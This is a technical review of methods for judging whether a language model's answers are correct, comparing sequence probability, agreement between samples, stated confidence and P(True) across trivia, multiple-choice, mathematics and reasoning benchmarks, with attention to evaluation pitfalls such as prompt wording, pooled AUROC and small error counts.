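Scoring the reference answer instead of the model's own answer raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.783 in the original context. The higher figure is misleading because a system in use has no reference answer to score. Other choices mattered less. Using only the first token's probability instead of the geometric mean changed the gap by 0.070 in the bare context and 0.026 in the original one, and requiring an exact match with the reference changed it by about 0.03 in both.

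The shift was at least as large in four bigger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. It averaged only 0.043 when the models chose a lettered option, and the same signal always remained better. The problem therefore mainly affects short free-text answers, at least for models that answer without reasoning first, the only kind Kim and Kang tested. For such answers, readers can conclude little from a claim that stated confidence beats sequence probability, or the reverse, unless they have the full prompt.

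### Easy and hard questions together

Suppose a test asks for one-sentence definitions of 100 common words and the surnames of 100 obscure mayors. The model gets 90 definitions and 30 surnames right. Signal A scores every definition 0.9 and every surname 0.3. Signal B ranks every right answer above every wrong one within each task, but scores every definition below every surname. Raw sequence probability could behave somewhat like signal B, because sentences are longer than surnames and longer answers tend to get lower probabilities.

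| | AUROC, definitions | AUROC, mayors | AUROC, all 200 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Signal B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 |

The pooled AUROC uses 9,600 pairs of right and wrong answers, and 6,300 of them match a right definition with a wrong mayor. Signal A orders all 6,300 correctly just by ranking definitions above mayors, while signal B orders them all incorrectly.

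Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the general relationship as

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=\lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}}+(1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of right-wrong pairs that come from the same group. In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.31. The groups can also be single questions, and if a test has only one answer per question, $\lambda$ is 0. Its AUROC then can't show whether a signal reflects anything about the particular answer beyond the difficulty of the question.

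Differences in problem difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC. Bulut scored 192,315 solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. Most problems (92%) had only one other attempt. The score had an AUROC of 0.873 without using the solution's text. It isn't a practical signal because it needs an answer key for the other attempts, but its AUROC matches or exceeds many published results for probes of hidden states.

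Bulut also reconstructed one of those probes, which predicts success from a model's hidden state after four tokens of reasoning. Its pooled AUROC was 0.849, but within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong attempts, its AUROC was 0.496, about chance.

A pooled AUROC is still useful to the publisher's editors if their queue has the same mix of questions as the test, since Signal A would correctly put the questions about mayors first. But Signal A would be useless on a day when every question was about mayors, so a comparison should report each task separately. It should also include a baseline that predicts correctness from the question alone. In Bulut's own test of early reasoning signals, such a baseline had an AUROC of 0.83, and adding the signals raised it to 0.85, a gain well within the noise.

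*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) evaluates signals for choosing among several answers to one question by calculating AUROC for each problem and then averaging across problems.

### Missing confidence scores

A model asked for its confidence sometimes ignores the requested format or runs out of tokens before giving a number. In Kim and Kang's experiments, Ministral-3-8B often gave long answers to questions about misconceptions and hit the 32-token limit before giving its confidence. When the researchers asked for a number from 0 to 100 and kept only replies with the right label, they lost 74% of Llama-3-8B's answers but at most 1% of any other model's.

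Evaluators often drop answers that lack a readable confidence score. This does little harm if the dropped answers are a random sample, but rambling replies that reach the token limit may well be wrong more often than short ones. If an evaluator measures stated confidence only on the remaining answers but measures agreement on the full set, the two AUROCs are calculated on different sets of answers.

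The simplest remedy is to evaluate every signal on the same answers and report how many answers were excluded. An evaluator can also repeat the comparison with unscored answers ranked last, as they would be in a system that sends them to a person. The way failures are handled can change the results. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), a study of African languages and English, found that counting unreadable replies as wrong raised the calibration error by 0.029 to 0.056 on average.

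In extreme cases, a model states too few confidence scores for its AUROC to be meaningful. *ReFIne* (2025) reports a seemingly high AUROC for one model on competition mathematics but dismisses it because the model stated a confidence in fewer than 7% of its outputs.

### Too few right or wrong answers

The precision of an AUROC depends on how many answers are right and how many are wrong, and the smaller number usually limits it. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 99 trivia questions, and one model got only nine wrong and the other eight. With nine wrong answers, each is in a ninth of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so moving one wrong answer from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top lowers the AUROC by 0.11.

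For one of the models, averaging stated confidence with agreement raised the AUROC from 0.956 to 0.973. But the 95% interval for the change ran from −0.029 to 0.086, so the average may have been no better. The labels were also unreliable. When the researchers checked by hand the answers that the program had marked wrong, they found that about a third were not clear errors. The check raised measured accuracy from 86% to 91% for one model and from 88% to 92% for the other.

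More questions do little to narrow the intervals if nearly all the answers get the same label. Cacioli used 524 trivia questions, but the intervals were still wide for models that answered only a few percent of them correctly.

A paired bootstrap shows whether the difference between two signals' AUROCs is larger than the noise. The evaluator draws questions at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, and computes both AUROCs on it. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form an interval. If the interval includes zero, the comparison doesn't establish which signal is better. When there are several answers per question, the evaluator should draw each question with all its answers, because answers to the same question are not independent.

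### Changes in wording

Equivalent prompts can produce different confidence scores for the same answer. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) wrote ten versions of the instruction to answer a question, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They tested ten confidence methods on 11 models and measured how much each method's score varied across the versions that led to equivalent answers. On a set of science questions, the average standard deviation was 0.06 for sequence probability, 0.05 for P(True) and 0.01 for stated confidence.

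On the same questions, stated confidence had the lowest AUROC of the three signals (0.64, against 0.68 and 0.73), and it hardly changed even when the answer's meaning did. Its stability doesn't make it the best signal, because even a constant score would be stable, and it couldn't rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Xia and colleagues left out agreement because their measures already depend on comparing several answers.

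Small changes in confidence can also alter the ranking. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for confidence in three equivalent ways. One model's AUROC was 0.959 with the original wording and 0.927 and 0.909 with the other two. Because the comparison included only eight errors, it illustrates the risk but doesn't measure it well.

The wording of the answer also affects stated confidence. When Kim and Kang gave the models two correct forms of the same trivia answer, stated confidence was on average 0.114 higher for the dataset's standard form than for its first listed alternative. None of these tests reworded the question, so they don't show how the signals respond when users phrase it differently. Researchers should try several wordings and report the spread of results. If they use only the best wording, they should choose it on separate questions and do an equally thorough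 search for every signal.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Two signals are comparable if the evaluator uses the same version of each of these for both:

- the model, the questions and the exact answers, including the treatment of missing scores
- the correctness labels, from a source that doesn't share a bias with either signal
- the prompt that produced the answers, which should also be the context for reading their probabilities
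- the mix of easy and hard questions, with separate results for each task
- the rules for tied scores and for drawing the risk-coverage curve, since interpolation alone can change the order of the signals

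## Which signal works best on factual and multiple-choice questions?

A model can get a fact wrong because it doesn't know the answer or because it has learned a false one. The signals respond differently to these two errors, and they also respond differently when the model chooses from a list instead of writing its own answer.

### What a wrong fact looks like to each signal

If a model has no information about an obscure mayor, it may spread its probability over many plausible surnames when asked for the mayor's name. If 20 surnames have a probability of 0.05 each, whichever one the model writes has a sequence probability of 0.05, and ten samples will contain about eight different surnames. The low probability and the disagreement between samples both indicate a likely error. Stated confidence may not, because the model can write "90%" after an invented name as easily as after a real one.

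If a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia and gives that answer with a probability of 0.9, about nine in ten sampled answers will be Sydney, and the stated confidence will probably be high too. None of these signals can distinguish this error from a correct answer that the model gives with equal confidence.

Sequence probability can also give a false alarm when the model is right but divides its probability among several wordings.

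| Case | Sequence probability | Agreement | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model guesses among many names | Low | Low | Often high |
| The model has learned a false fact | High | High | Usually high |
| The model is right but could word the answer in several ways | Low | High, if the grouping works | Usually high |

On free-text questions, sequence probability should do well when answers are short and usually worded the same way, and agreement should do better when the wording varies.

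### Results on trivia questions

Hobelsberger and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B at a temperature of 0.7. They used about 1,000 trivia questions for stated confidence and 500 for the other signals. Their agreement score is the average similarity in meaning between every two of five samples.

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on trivia, mathematics and code, using two small Qwen3 models, two small Llama 3.2 models and the much larger DeepSeek-V3. One of the methods is also an average similarity between samples, which allows a fairly direct comparison.

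The table gives AUROCs for free-text TriviaQA answers produced without a chain of thought. The correctness labels in every row are based on TriviaQA's reference answers. The 2025 row comes from Hobelsberger and colleagues, and the 2026 rows from Ou and colleagues.

| Test | Model | Sequence probability | Average similarity | Stated confidence | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.841 | 0.793 | 0.700 | not tested |
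| 2026 | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.597 | 0.836 | 0.518 | 0.487 |
| 2026 | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.618 | 0.814 | 0.604 | 0.523 |
| 2026 | Qwen3-4B | 0.847 | 0.757 | 0.731 | 0.858 |
| 2026 | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.676 | 0.699 | 0.577 | 0.650 |

Stated confidence scores below both sequence probability and average similarity in every row, and neither of those two consistently beats the other. Ou and colleagues conclude that two agreement scores, average similarity and the fractional count of meanings, consistently outperform the other methods. They base this on average ranks across seven measures, some of which assess calibration. Plain sequence probability, however, beat both agreement scores by about nine points at ranking Qwen3-4B's trivia answers.

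P(True) varies the most between models. It is the best signal in Qwen3-4B but slightly worse than chance in Llama 3.2 3B. The two models are nearly the same size, so size alone can't explain the difference.

The comparison with stated confidence is weakened because Llama 3.2 1B probably gave different and less accurate answers when the prompt also asked for its confidence. Its stated confidence and sequence probability had similar AUROCs (0.604 and 0.618), but their AURCs were 0.815 and 0.648. Two signals that rank the same answers about equally well would be unlikely to differ so much in AURC. In the 2025 test, too, 50% of answers were right in the stated-confidence run, compared with 61% in the sequence-probability run.

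The ranking of the signals also changes with the task. For Qwen3-4B, stated confidence was the worst of the four signals on trivia but the best on a set of 164 programming problems, with an AUROC of 0.658. The AUROC of sequence probability fell to 0.475 on the programming problems. With so few problems, each figure is uncertain by about 0.05, but the drop in sequence probability is far larger than that.

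### One model, opposite results

Sequence probability is the better signal in one of the table's two rows for Llama 3.2 3B, but average similarity is better by 24 points in the other. Average similarity scored about the same in both tests (0.793 and 0.836), so the main open question is why sequence probability did so badly in the 2026 test.

Ou and colleagues' calibration results imply that nearly all of Llama 3.2 3B's answers had a sequence probability close to zero. The paper reports the expected calibration error and the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Both measures roughly equal the model's accuracy when a signal is close to zero for every answer. For sequence probability, both were 0.518, and the paper's other figures point to an accuracy of about 52%.

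The geometric mean of the token probabilities was much higher, and its calibration error of 0.379 implies an average of about 0.9. It takes more than 40 tokens at 0.9 to bring a product below 0.01, so the model was probably writing long replies instead of just names. Most of the tokens in a long reply reflect phrasing or added detail. Length normalisation barely helped (AUROC 0.606) because the few tokens that name the answer are still averaged with dozens of others. Average similarity is less affected because it compares the meanings of the replies.

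Qwen3-1.7B doesn't show this pattern. Its calibration error (0.524) and Brier score (0.369) are too far apart for all its sequence probabilities to have been near zero.

If the 2025 prompt led Llama 3.2 3B to give shorter replies, that would explain the reversal. Kim and Kang's experiment showed that the prompt can strongly affect this signal. The correctness labels could also contribute if they were based on word overlap, but they are less likely to explain all 24 points.

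### Larger models and harder questions

Four of the five models that Ou and colleagues tested have 4 billion parameters or fewer. The exception is DeepSeek-V3, where average similarity had an AUROC of only 0.573 on trivia questions. DeepSeek-V3 answered about three quarters of the questions correctly, and its samples for most of them were probably nearly identical, so similarity scores could do little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Ou and colleagues could not compute sequence probability for this model, so their results don't show whether that signal would have done better.

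Sequence probability ranked GPT-4.1's answers well in Wang and Stengel-Eskin's test on SimpleQA, but this is only limited evidence because it comes from one model on one dataset. Neither GPT-4.1 nor DeepSeek-V3 is close to the strongest models of late 2026.

### Answers found in a passage

Hobelsberger and colleagues also used SQuAD 2.0, in which the answer is a short phrase in a passage given to the model. They removed the questions that the passage doesn't answer. Sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.836, average similarity 0.758 and stated confidence 0.573. The figure for sequence probability is less certain than the one for trivia, because it comes from 310 questions and the model got only about 34 of them wrong.

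Stated confidence worked worst on the passage questions. With the passage in view, the model almost always gave a high number, so its confidence differed little between right and wrong answers. Stated confidence averaged 98% on these questions and 68% on trivia, where its AUROC was 0.700.

Hobelsberger and colleagues tried to repair this by sampling five answers, each with its own stated confidence. The new score is the total confidence of the samples that gave the majority answer, divided by the total confidence of all five:

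$$\hat C=\frac{\sum_{i}\mathbb{1}[y_i=\tilde y]\,C_i}{\sum_i C_i}$$

Here $\tilde y$ is the majority answer. The AUROC on the passage questions rose from 0.573 to 0.746. Most of that gain probably comes from agreement among the samples, because if every $C_i$ is about 98%, the weights cancel and the score is the share of samples that gave the majority answer. On trivia, where the stated numbers varied more, the score did no better than a single stated number (0.690 against 0.700).

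### Short answers and slightly longer ones

If the length of the replies explains the reversal in Llama 3.2 3B, sequence probability should do worse relative to agreement as answers get longer. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) provides a test of this, with results for about 30 methods on Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, both base models (not instruction-tuned).

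They measured ranking with the prediction rejection ratio. It compares the area under a signal's curve of average answer quality against the share of answers rejected with the areas for a random order and a perfect one:

$$\text{PRR}=\frac{A_{\text{signal}}-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}}-A_{\text{random}}}$$

These values can't be compared directly with AUROCs, because a random order scores 0 instead of 0.5. For free-text answers, another model scores quality by rating how well the reply supports the reference answer, so a long reply that contains the right name isn't marked down for its extra words.

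The table pools all their tasks and both models, sorted by the length of the answer in characters.

| Signal | 1–2 characters | 3–6 | 7–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Geometric mean | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Average similarity, by entailment | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| P(True) | −0.05 | −0.22 | −0.51 |

Sequence probability works better than average similarity for the shortest answers, but average similarity works better once answers are as long as a full name. The columns contain different mixes of tasks, so length may not be the only cause. But the pattern fits the trivia results and appears within one set of experiments with the same models.

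On TriviaQA and the passage-based CoQA, methods that compare several samples generally did best. Sequence probability also did well, coming second on CoQA with Mistral. Vashurin and colleagues complain that many studies leave it out and compare new methods only with entropy scores, which are often weaker. For short answers, they recommend scores based on token probabilities, which often perform about as well as sampling methods and take far less computation.

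In their tests, P(True) usually ranked answers no better than chance. They suggest that the models were too small to judge their own knowledge. That explanation is doubtful because Qwen3-4B is smaller than either of their models and reached an AUROC of 0.858. It may matter more that their models were not instruction-tuned, since P(True) depends on the model treating "True or False?" as a question to answer.

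### When the model reasons before a short answer

Ou and colleagues repeated their trivia test with a prompt that asked for a chain of thought first. Average similarity then had the highest AUROC of the three main signals in all four small models:

| Model | Sequence probability | Average similarity | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.604 | 0.856 | 0.549 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.667 | 0.812 | 0.426 |
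| Qwen3-4B | 0.654 | 0.882 | 0.741 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.692 | 0.844 | 0.573 |

The change is largest for Qwen3-4B, where sequence probability led average similarity by nine points without reasoning but trailed it by 23 points with reasoning. With reasoning, the calibration error and Brier score of the model's sequence probability were almost equal (0.441 and 0.438), as expected if the score multiplied the probabilities of every token in the reasoning. The result therefore applies to the probability of the whole response. A score for the final answer alone has a different problem, because the reasoning has usually determined the answer by then.

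The margins of error are two to three times as wide as in the test without reasoning, so Ou and colleagues probably used fewer questions. Average similarity still leads by much more than those margins.

### Refusals

A model may decline to answer a question about an obscure fact. If it declines in all ten samples, the samples agree perfectly, and a stock refusal may also have a high sequence probability. Counting refusals as wrong answers therefore makes both signals look worse at detecting false facts than they are.

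*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) avoids this by having its judge model label refusals separately. When a question has a single correct answer, a response counts as correct only if it gives that answer and no conflicting one. The judge gets separate instructions for questions with several acceptable answers. To check the judge, a person labelled 150 answers of each type.

### Multiple choice

When a model answers a multiple-choice question directly with a letter, the probability of an answer isn't split among different wordings, so the probability of the token "B" is the full probability of that answer. With access to the probabilities of all the option letters, one short computation gives the model's full distribution over the answers. The labels marking answers as correct or incorrect are also more reliable, because a program only has to compare two letters.

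Sampling can then only estimate what the token probabilities show exactly. Suppose a model chooses its preferred option with a probability of 0.75 on one question and 0.55 on another. Token probabilities always rank the model's confidence higher on the first question. With ten samples per question at a temperature of 1, the number of samples that choose the preferred option will be tied about 12% of the time and in the wrong order another 12%.

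Vashurin and colleagues tested confidence signals on MMLU, using up to 100 questions from each academic subject. As one would expect, methods based on token probabilities worked best. Sequence probability ranked first for Stable LM and second for Mistral, behind another token-probability score that ignores alternatives that wouldn't change the meaning. Methods based on sampling did much worse, although they had done well on the free-text questions.

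The researchers also tested instruction-tuned versions of both models, along with GPT-4o-mini, using only the text of the replies. Agreement among sampled answers beat stated confidence on the free-text questions, but stated confidence was best on MMLU, most clearly with GPT-4o-mini. When a question has only a few options, agreement takes few distinct values and guesses often match by chance, so even a rough confidence estimate from the model can add information.

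These results don't settle whether stated confidence or the option's probability is better, because the two tests used different versions of the models. When Merdjanovska and colleagues compared both signals in one model, Qwen3-32B, on classification tasks, stated confidence did slightly better. The option's probability, even when read exactly, does little to separate correct from incorrect answers if the model puts nearly all its probability on one label in both cases.

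Every signal works less well on yes-or-no questions. On BoolQ, which takes its yes-or-no questions from real searches, Hobelsberger and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.673 for sequence probability and 0.646 for stated confidence. They did not score plain agreement on this set, but the confidence-weighted vote had an AUROC of 0.636 with separately drawn samples. The model got only about 105 of 500 questions wrong, so the differences between these scores could easily be noise.

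Separating correct answers from incorrect ones is hard partly because guesses are often right. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and guesses the other 40. A signal that perfectly separates knowledge from guessing still can't separate correct guesses from incorrect ones.

| Format | Lucky guesses | Wrong answers | Highest AUROC for this signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text with many possible answers | about 0 | 40 | 1.00 |
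| Four options | 10 | 30 | 0.93 |
| Yes or no | 20 | 20 | 0.88 |

A lower AUROC on multiple choice than on free text therefore doesn't mean that the model knows less about its own knowledge.

The advantage of option-letter probabilities depends on the model answering directly. In Cheng and colleagues' test on MMLU, these probabilities separated correct from incorrect answers less well after a chain of thought.

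## Which signal works best on mathematics and scientific reasoning?

Models usually reason at length before they answer a mathematics or science question, so the probability of the final answer is a poor guide to whether it is right. The main alternatives are the model's stated confidence, agreement between several attempts, and the probabilities of the tokens in the reasoning.

### Extracting and matching answers

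A solution can run to thousands of tokens, but a program can usually extract the final answer as one number or expression. Mallappa, for example, told the model to put its final answer in a LaTeX box. A program read the answer from the text after the model's end-of-thinking marker and checked it against the reference with math-verify, an open-source library.

Comparing answers character by character would treat 1/2, 0.5 and 2/4 as three different answers. A matching program instead removes formatting, parses each answer as a mathematical expression and checks whether two expressions have the same value, so it can group $\sqrt{8}$ with $2\sqrt{2}$. If the program can't parse an unusual form, it may both separate that answer from the other samples and mark it wrong. These mistakes can make agreement between samples look better at detecting errors than it is.

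Some responses have no usable answer. In Mallappa's test, 17.7% of attempts at competition problems reached the token limit and counted as wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested eight open models with eight samples per problem. On four-option science questions, Gemma 3 12B gave a computed value instead of an option letter about 7% of the time. Before Althoubi removed such replies, one model appeared to give 20 different answers on a test with four options.

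### Why numbers suit agreement

Correct attempts all end in the same number, but if a model makes an arithmetic slip in one attempt and misreads a condition in another, the two will probably end in different numbers. Wrong attempts can agree more easily on a question with four options, because there are only three wrong answers and one of them may be much more tempting than the others.

Althoubi measured how often wrong answers coincide. If a problem has $n$ wrong samples, and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, the chance that two wrong samples match is

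$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Eight wrong samples that split 4-2-1-1 give 0.25, and a 7-1 split gives 0.75. The table shows the average for two Qwen3 models with reasoning on. AIME is an American school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro covers academic subjects.

| Benchmark | Possible answers | If wrong answers were random | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
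|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.263 | 0.193 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.33 | 0.771 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 0.11 | 0.748 | 0.771 |

Wrong answers on AIME coincide far less often than wrong answers on GPQA. But they still coincide about 200 times as often as random numbers would, so many of them can't be independent slips. Presumably the same misunderstanding often leads to the same number. Wrong answers coincide about as often with ten options as with four, which suggests that the models keep choosing the same attractive wrong option.

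Agreement separated correct from incorrect answers better on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems with free-form answers, than on GPQA or MMLU-Pro. Its AUROCs for the two models were 0.918 and 0.939 on MATH-500, 0.742 and 0.773 on GPQA, and 0.723 and 0.771 on MMLU-Pro.

Lucky guesses, which limit every signal on multiple-choice tests, explain part of the loss on GPQA. For a model that either knows an answer or guesses at random, let $a$ be its accuracy and $c$ the chance that a guess is right. The share of questions it knows, $q$, and the highest AUROC its signals can reach are then

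$$q=\frac{a-c}{1-c},\qquad \text{AUROC}_{\max}=\frac{q+\tfrac12(1-q)\,c}{a}$$

Gemma 3 12B scored 38.6% on GPQA after Althoubi excluded replies without an option letter. By this formula, it could answer only 18% of the questions without guessing, and 53% of its correct answers were lucky guesses. Its agreement AUROC was low, at 0.605, but guessing limited it to 0.735. For the two reasoning Qwen models, the limit was above 0.90 on GPQA and about 0.99 on MMLU-Pro. Guessing therefore can't account for most of their shortfall, and repeated wrong answers are the likelier cause.

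### Stated confidence and agreement on 17 tasks

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, by Del and colleagues, is the fullest comparison of the two signals in reasoning models. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B on three mathematics tasks, eight in science and related subjects (which they take to include health and economics), and six in the humanities (which they take to include law and business). All the tasks are multiple choice except AIME and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

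For each question, the researchers generated ten responses, each with reasoning, an answer and a stated confidence. They repeatedly drew $K$ of the ten at random and scored the majority answer in three ways. The first score was the agreement among the samples, the second was the average confidence stated in the samples that gave the majority answer, and the third was the unweighted average of the first two. The table gives AUROCs averaged over models and tasks.

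| Domain | Signal | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 5 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Stated confidence | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| | Agreement | – | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| | Combined | – | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| Science | Stated confidence | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
| | Agreement | – | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| | Combined | – | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | Stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.726 |
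| | Agreement | – | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| | Combined | – | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.770 |

Agreement starts low partly because it is so coarse. Two samples either match or don't, so the score has only two levels. If two samples match with probability $t$ when the chosen answer is right and $f$ when it is wrong, then

$$\text{AUROC}=\tfrac12(1+t-f)$$

The mathematics figure of 0.706 therefore means that matches were about 41 percentage points more common for right answers than for wrong ones. This difference is substantial, but all matching pairs still receive the same score.

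In all three domains, a score combining stated confidence with agreement between samples separated correct from incorrect answers better with two samples than either signal alone did with eight. Stated confidence can rank answers that have the same level of agreement, which probably explains much of the gain. The exact weights hardly mattered, as long as both signals had some weight. Combining the signals helped most in mathematics and with few samples, where they were least correlated.

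### Does agreement ever overtake stated confidence?

Del and colleagues conclude that agreement does not overtake stated confidence with up to eight samples. That is true of the three domain averages, but not of every task. In this table, each cell gives the AUROC of stated confidence first and agreement second:

| Task | Questions | K = 2 | K = 5 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 60 | 0.672 / 0.826 | 0.788 / 0.859 | 0.817 / 0.900 |
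| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.719 / 0.633 | 0.759 / 0.682 | 0.775 / 0.707 |
| MMLU-Pro mathematics | 1,351 | 0.811 / 0.661 | 0.845 / 0.741 | 0.849 / 0.776 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.768 / 0.663 | 0.802 / 0.733 | 0.808 / 0.754 |
| Physics | 1,299 | 0.761 / 0.706 | 0.783 / 0.770 | 0.786 / 0.794 |
| Engineering | 969 | 0.809 / 0.746 | 0.825 / 0.819 | 0.830 / 0.835 |
| Law | 1,101 | 0.585 / 0.614 | 0.596 / 0.655 | 0.594 / 0.668 |

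Agreement leads on AIME and law at every number of samples. It also leads on physics and engineering with eight samples, though by less than a point. Stated confidence leads on the other 13 tasks.

AIME has only 60 problems but makes up a third of the mathematics average. With eight samples, excluding AIME would increase stated confidence's lead over agreement in mathematics from about two points to about seven.

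The result on AIME also depends on the model. These are the figures for eight samples:

| Model | Problems wrong (approx.) | Stated confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 1 | 0.793 | 0.924 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 | 0.706 | 0.880 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 15 | 0.952 | 0.897 |

The figures for gpt-oss-20b depend almost entirely on where one wrong answer falls in the ranking, and their standard deviations are about 0.14. DeepSeek made the most errors, so its AUROCs are the most informative of the three, and stated confidence has the highest. The published standard deviations understate the uncertainty because the researchers resampled only the responses, not the questions, which leaves out the effect of having only 60 problems.

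The form of the answer alone doesn't predict how well agreement works. GSM8K's answers are numbers, yet agreement does worse there than on multiple-choice engineering questions. The models get about 95% of GSM8K problems right, and Qwen3's agreement had an AUROC of only 0.597 with eight samples. Qwen3 must have repeated most of its wrong answers about as consistently as its right ones, though some of those answers may have been marked wrong because of errors in the answer key. Agreement is most useful when a problem is hard enough for the attempts to diverge.

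*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), an audit of 265,000 samples, found no signal reliable enough to use alone on GPQA or AIME.

### Six ways of asking a reasoning model

For the main comparison, Del and colleagues used a prompt that encourages the model to reflect on how certain it is. They also tried two other prompts, and three methods in which a second run reads the finished reasoning and rates the answer. The table gives AUROCs for the three mathematics, three science and three humanities tasks.

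| Method | Mathematics | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and number | 0.732 | 0.772 | 0.700 |
| Check the reasoning, then give a number | 0.708 | 0.770 | 0.706 |
| Reflect on certainty, then give a number | 0.694 | 0.761 | 0.714 |
| Second run rates the answer | 0.704 | 0.762 | 0.718 |
| Second run checks the steps | 0.738 | 0.764 | 0.715 |
| Second run looks for hedging | 0.676 | 0.720 | 0.680 |

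Looking for hedging was the worst method in every domain. The other differences are small, and some may be noise, since the reflective prompt scored 0.713 on the same mathematics tasks in the main comparison. A second run also has to read a long trace, and it helped far less than drawing a second sample and combining the two signals.

The plain request for confidence works better than the reflective one in mathematics, and Del and colleagues report that the plain request helped substantially on AIME. Agreement therefore leads on AIME partly because of the prompt they chose for stated confidence.

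### Long and short thinking

Del and colleagues compared gpt-oss-20b's high and low reasoning settings on mathematics, physics and psychology, using the same total number of tokens for each. With long reasoning, agreement between samples was a markedly weaker signal of correctness, while stated confidence remained a strong one and improved with more samples.

Althoubi found a similar pattern in Qwen3. On MATH-500, turning reasoning on lowered the AUROC of agreement from 0.952 to 0.918 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.956 to 0.939 in the larger one. Pooled over four other benchmarks, the AUROC fell by about six points in both models. However, the drop appeared on only three of the five benchmarks.

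Reasoning can still be a good choice despite a lower AUROC. It raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME from 19% to 72%, leaving far fewer errors to find, and those may mostly be ones the model repeats.

On mathematics problems, stated confidence separates correct from incorrect answers better when the model reasons first. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, varied how long a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reasoned, adding the word "Wait" whenever it would have stopped early. On 134 mathematics problems, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.59 with no reasoning and 0.73 after about 200 tokens. Semantic entropy, computed from ten short answers without reasoning, reached 0.86 with about the same number of tokens. Stated confidence nearly matched semantic entropy after 3,500 tokens of reasoning, but on factual questions it did so after only about 200.

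However, the two methods scored different answers. The majority answer among the ten short answers was correct on only 25% of the mathematics problems, while 200 tokens of reasoning gave 56% accuracy. Someone who needs solutions would probably prefer the reasoning, even though it ranks correct answers above incorrect ones less reliably.

### Confidence along the reasoning

Agreement and stated confidence don't use token probabilities. In a reasoning model, though, the probability of the final answer's tokens is an unstable signal of correctness. Althoubi fitted a weighted sum of six signals to predict correctness on MATH-500. In Qwen3-8B, the answer's log probability had a positive weight with reasoning off (+0.129) and a negative one with reasoning on (−0.176). The negative weight means that a more probable answer was more likely to be wrong when the other five signals were held fixed. In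 Qwen3-32B, the weight was negative in both modes.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) argues that a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread across its reasoning trace instead of concentrated in the answer token. Several recent methods therefore score the whole trace.

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) treats uncertainty as a series that changes from token to token. At every step, the researchers computed three measures for both the next token and the eventual answer: entropy, $p(1-p)$ for the chosen token, and an estimate of how sensitive the prediction is to the model's parameters. They summarized each of the six resulting series with five features: its early, middle and late averages, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. They then trained a simple classifier to predict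 correctness from these 30 numbers.

On GSM8K, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.727 and 0.807 across five models of up to 8 billion parameters, compared with 0.491 to 0.728 for the plain average of token confidence. Uncertainty fell more steeply and less evenly in correct traces than in incorrect ones. The classifier was much less dependable on ProntoQA, a set of small logic puzzles, where its AUROC ranged from 0.519 to 0.799.

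Using only the first 300 tokens of a trace, the classifier reached an AUROC of up to 0.801 on GSM8K. That could help a system abandon a bad attempt early. But the test had only one trace per question, so the classifier may mainly detect hard questions, as the early probe that Bulut reconstructed seemed to do.

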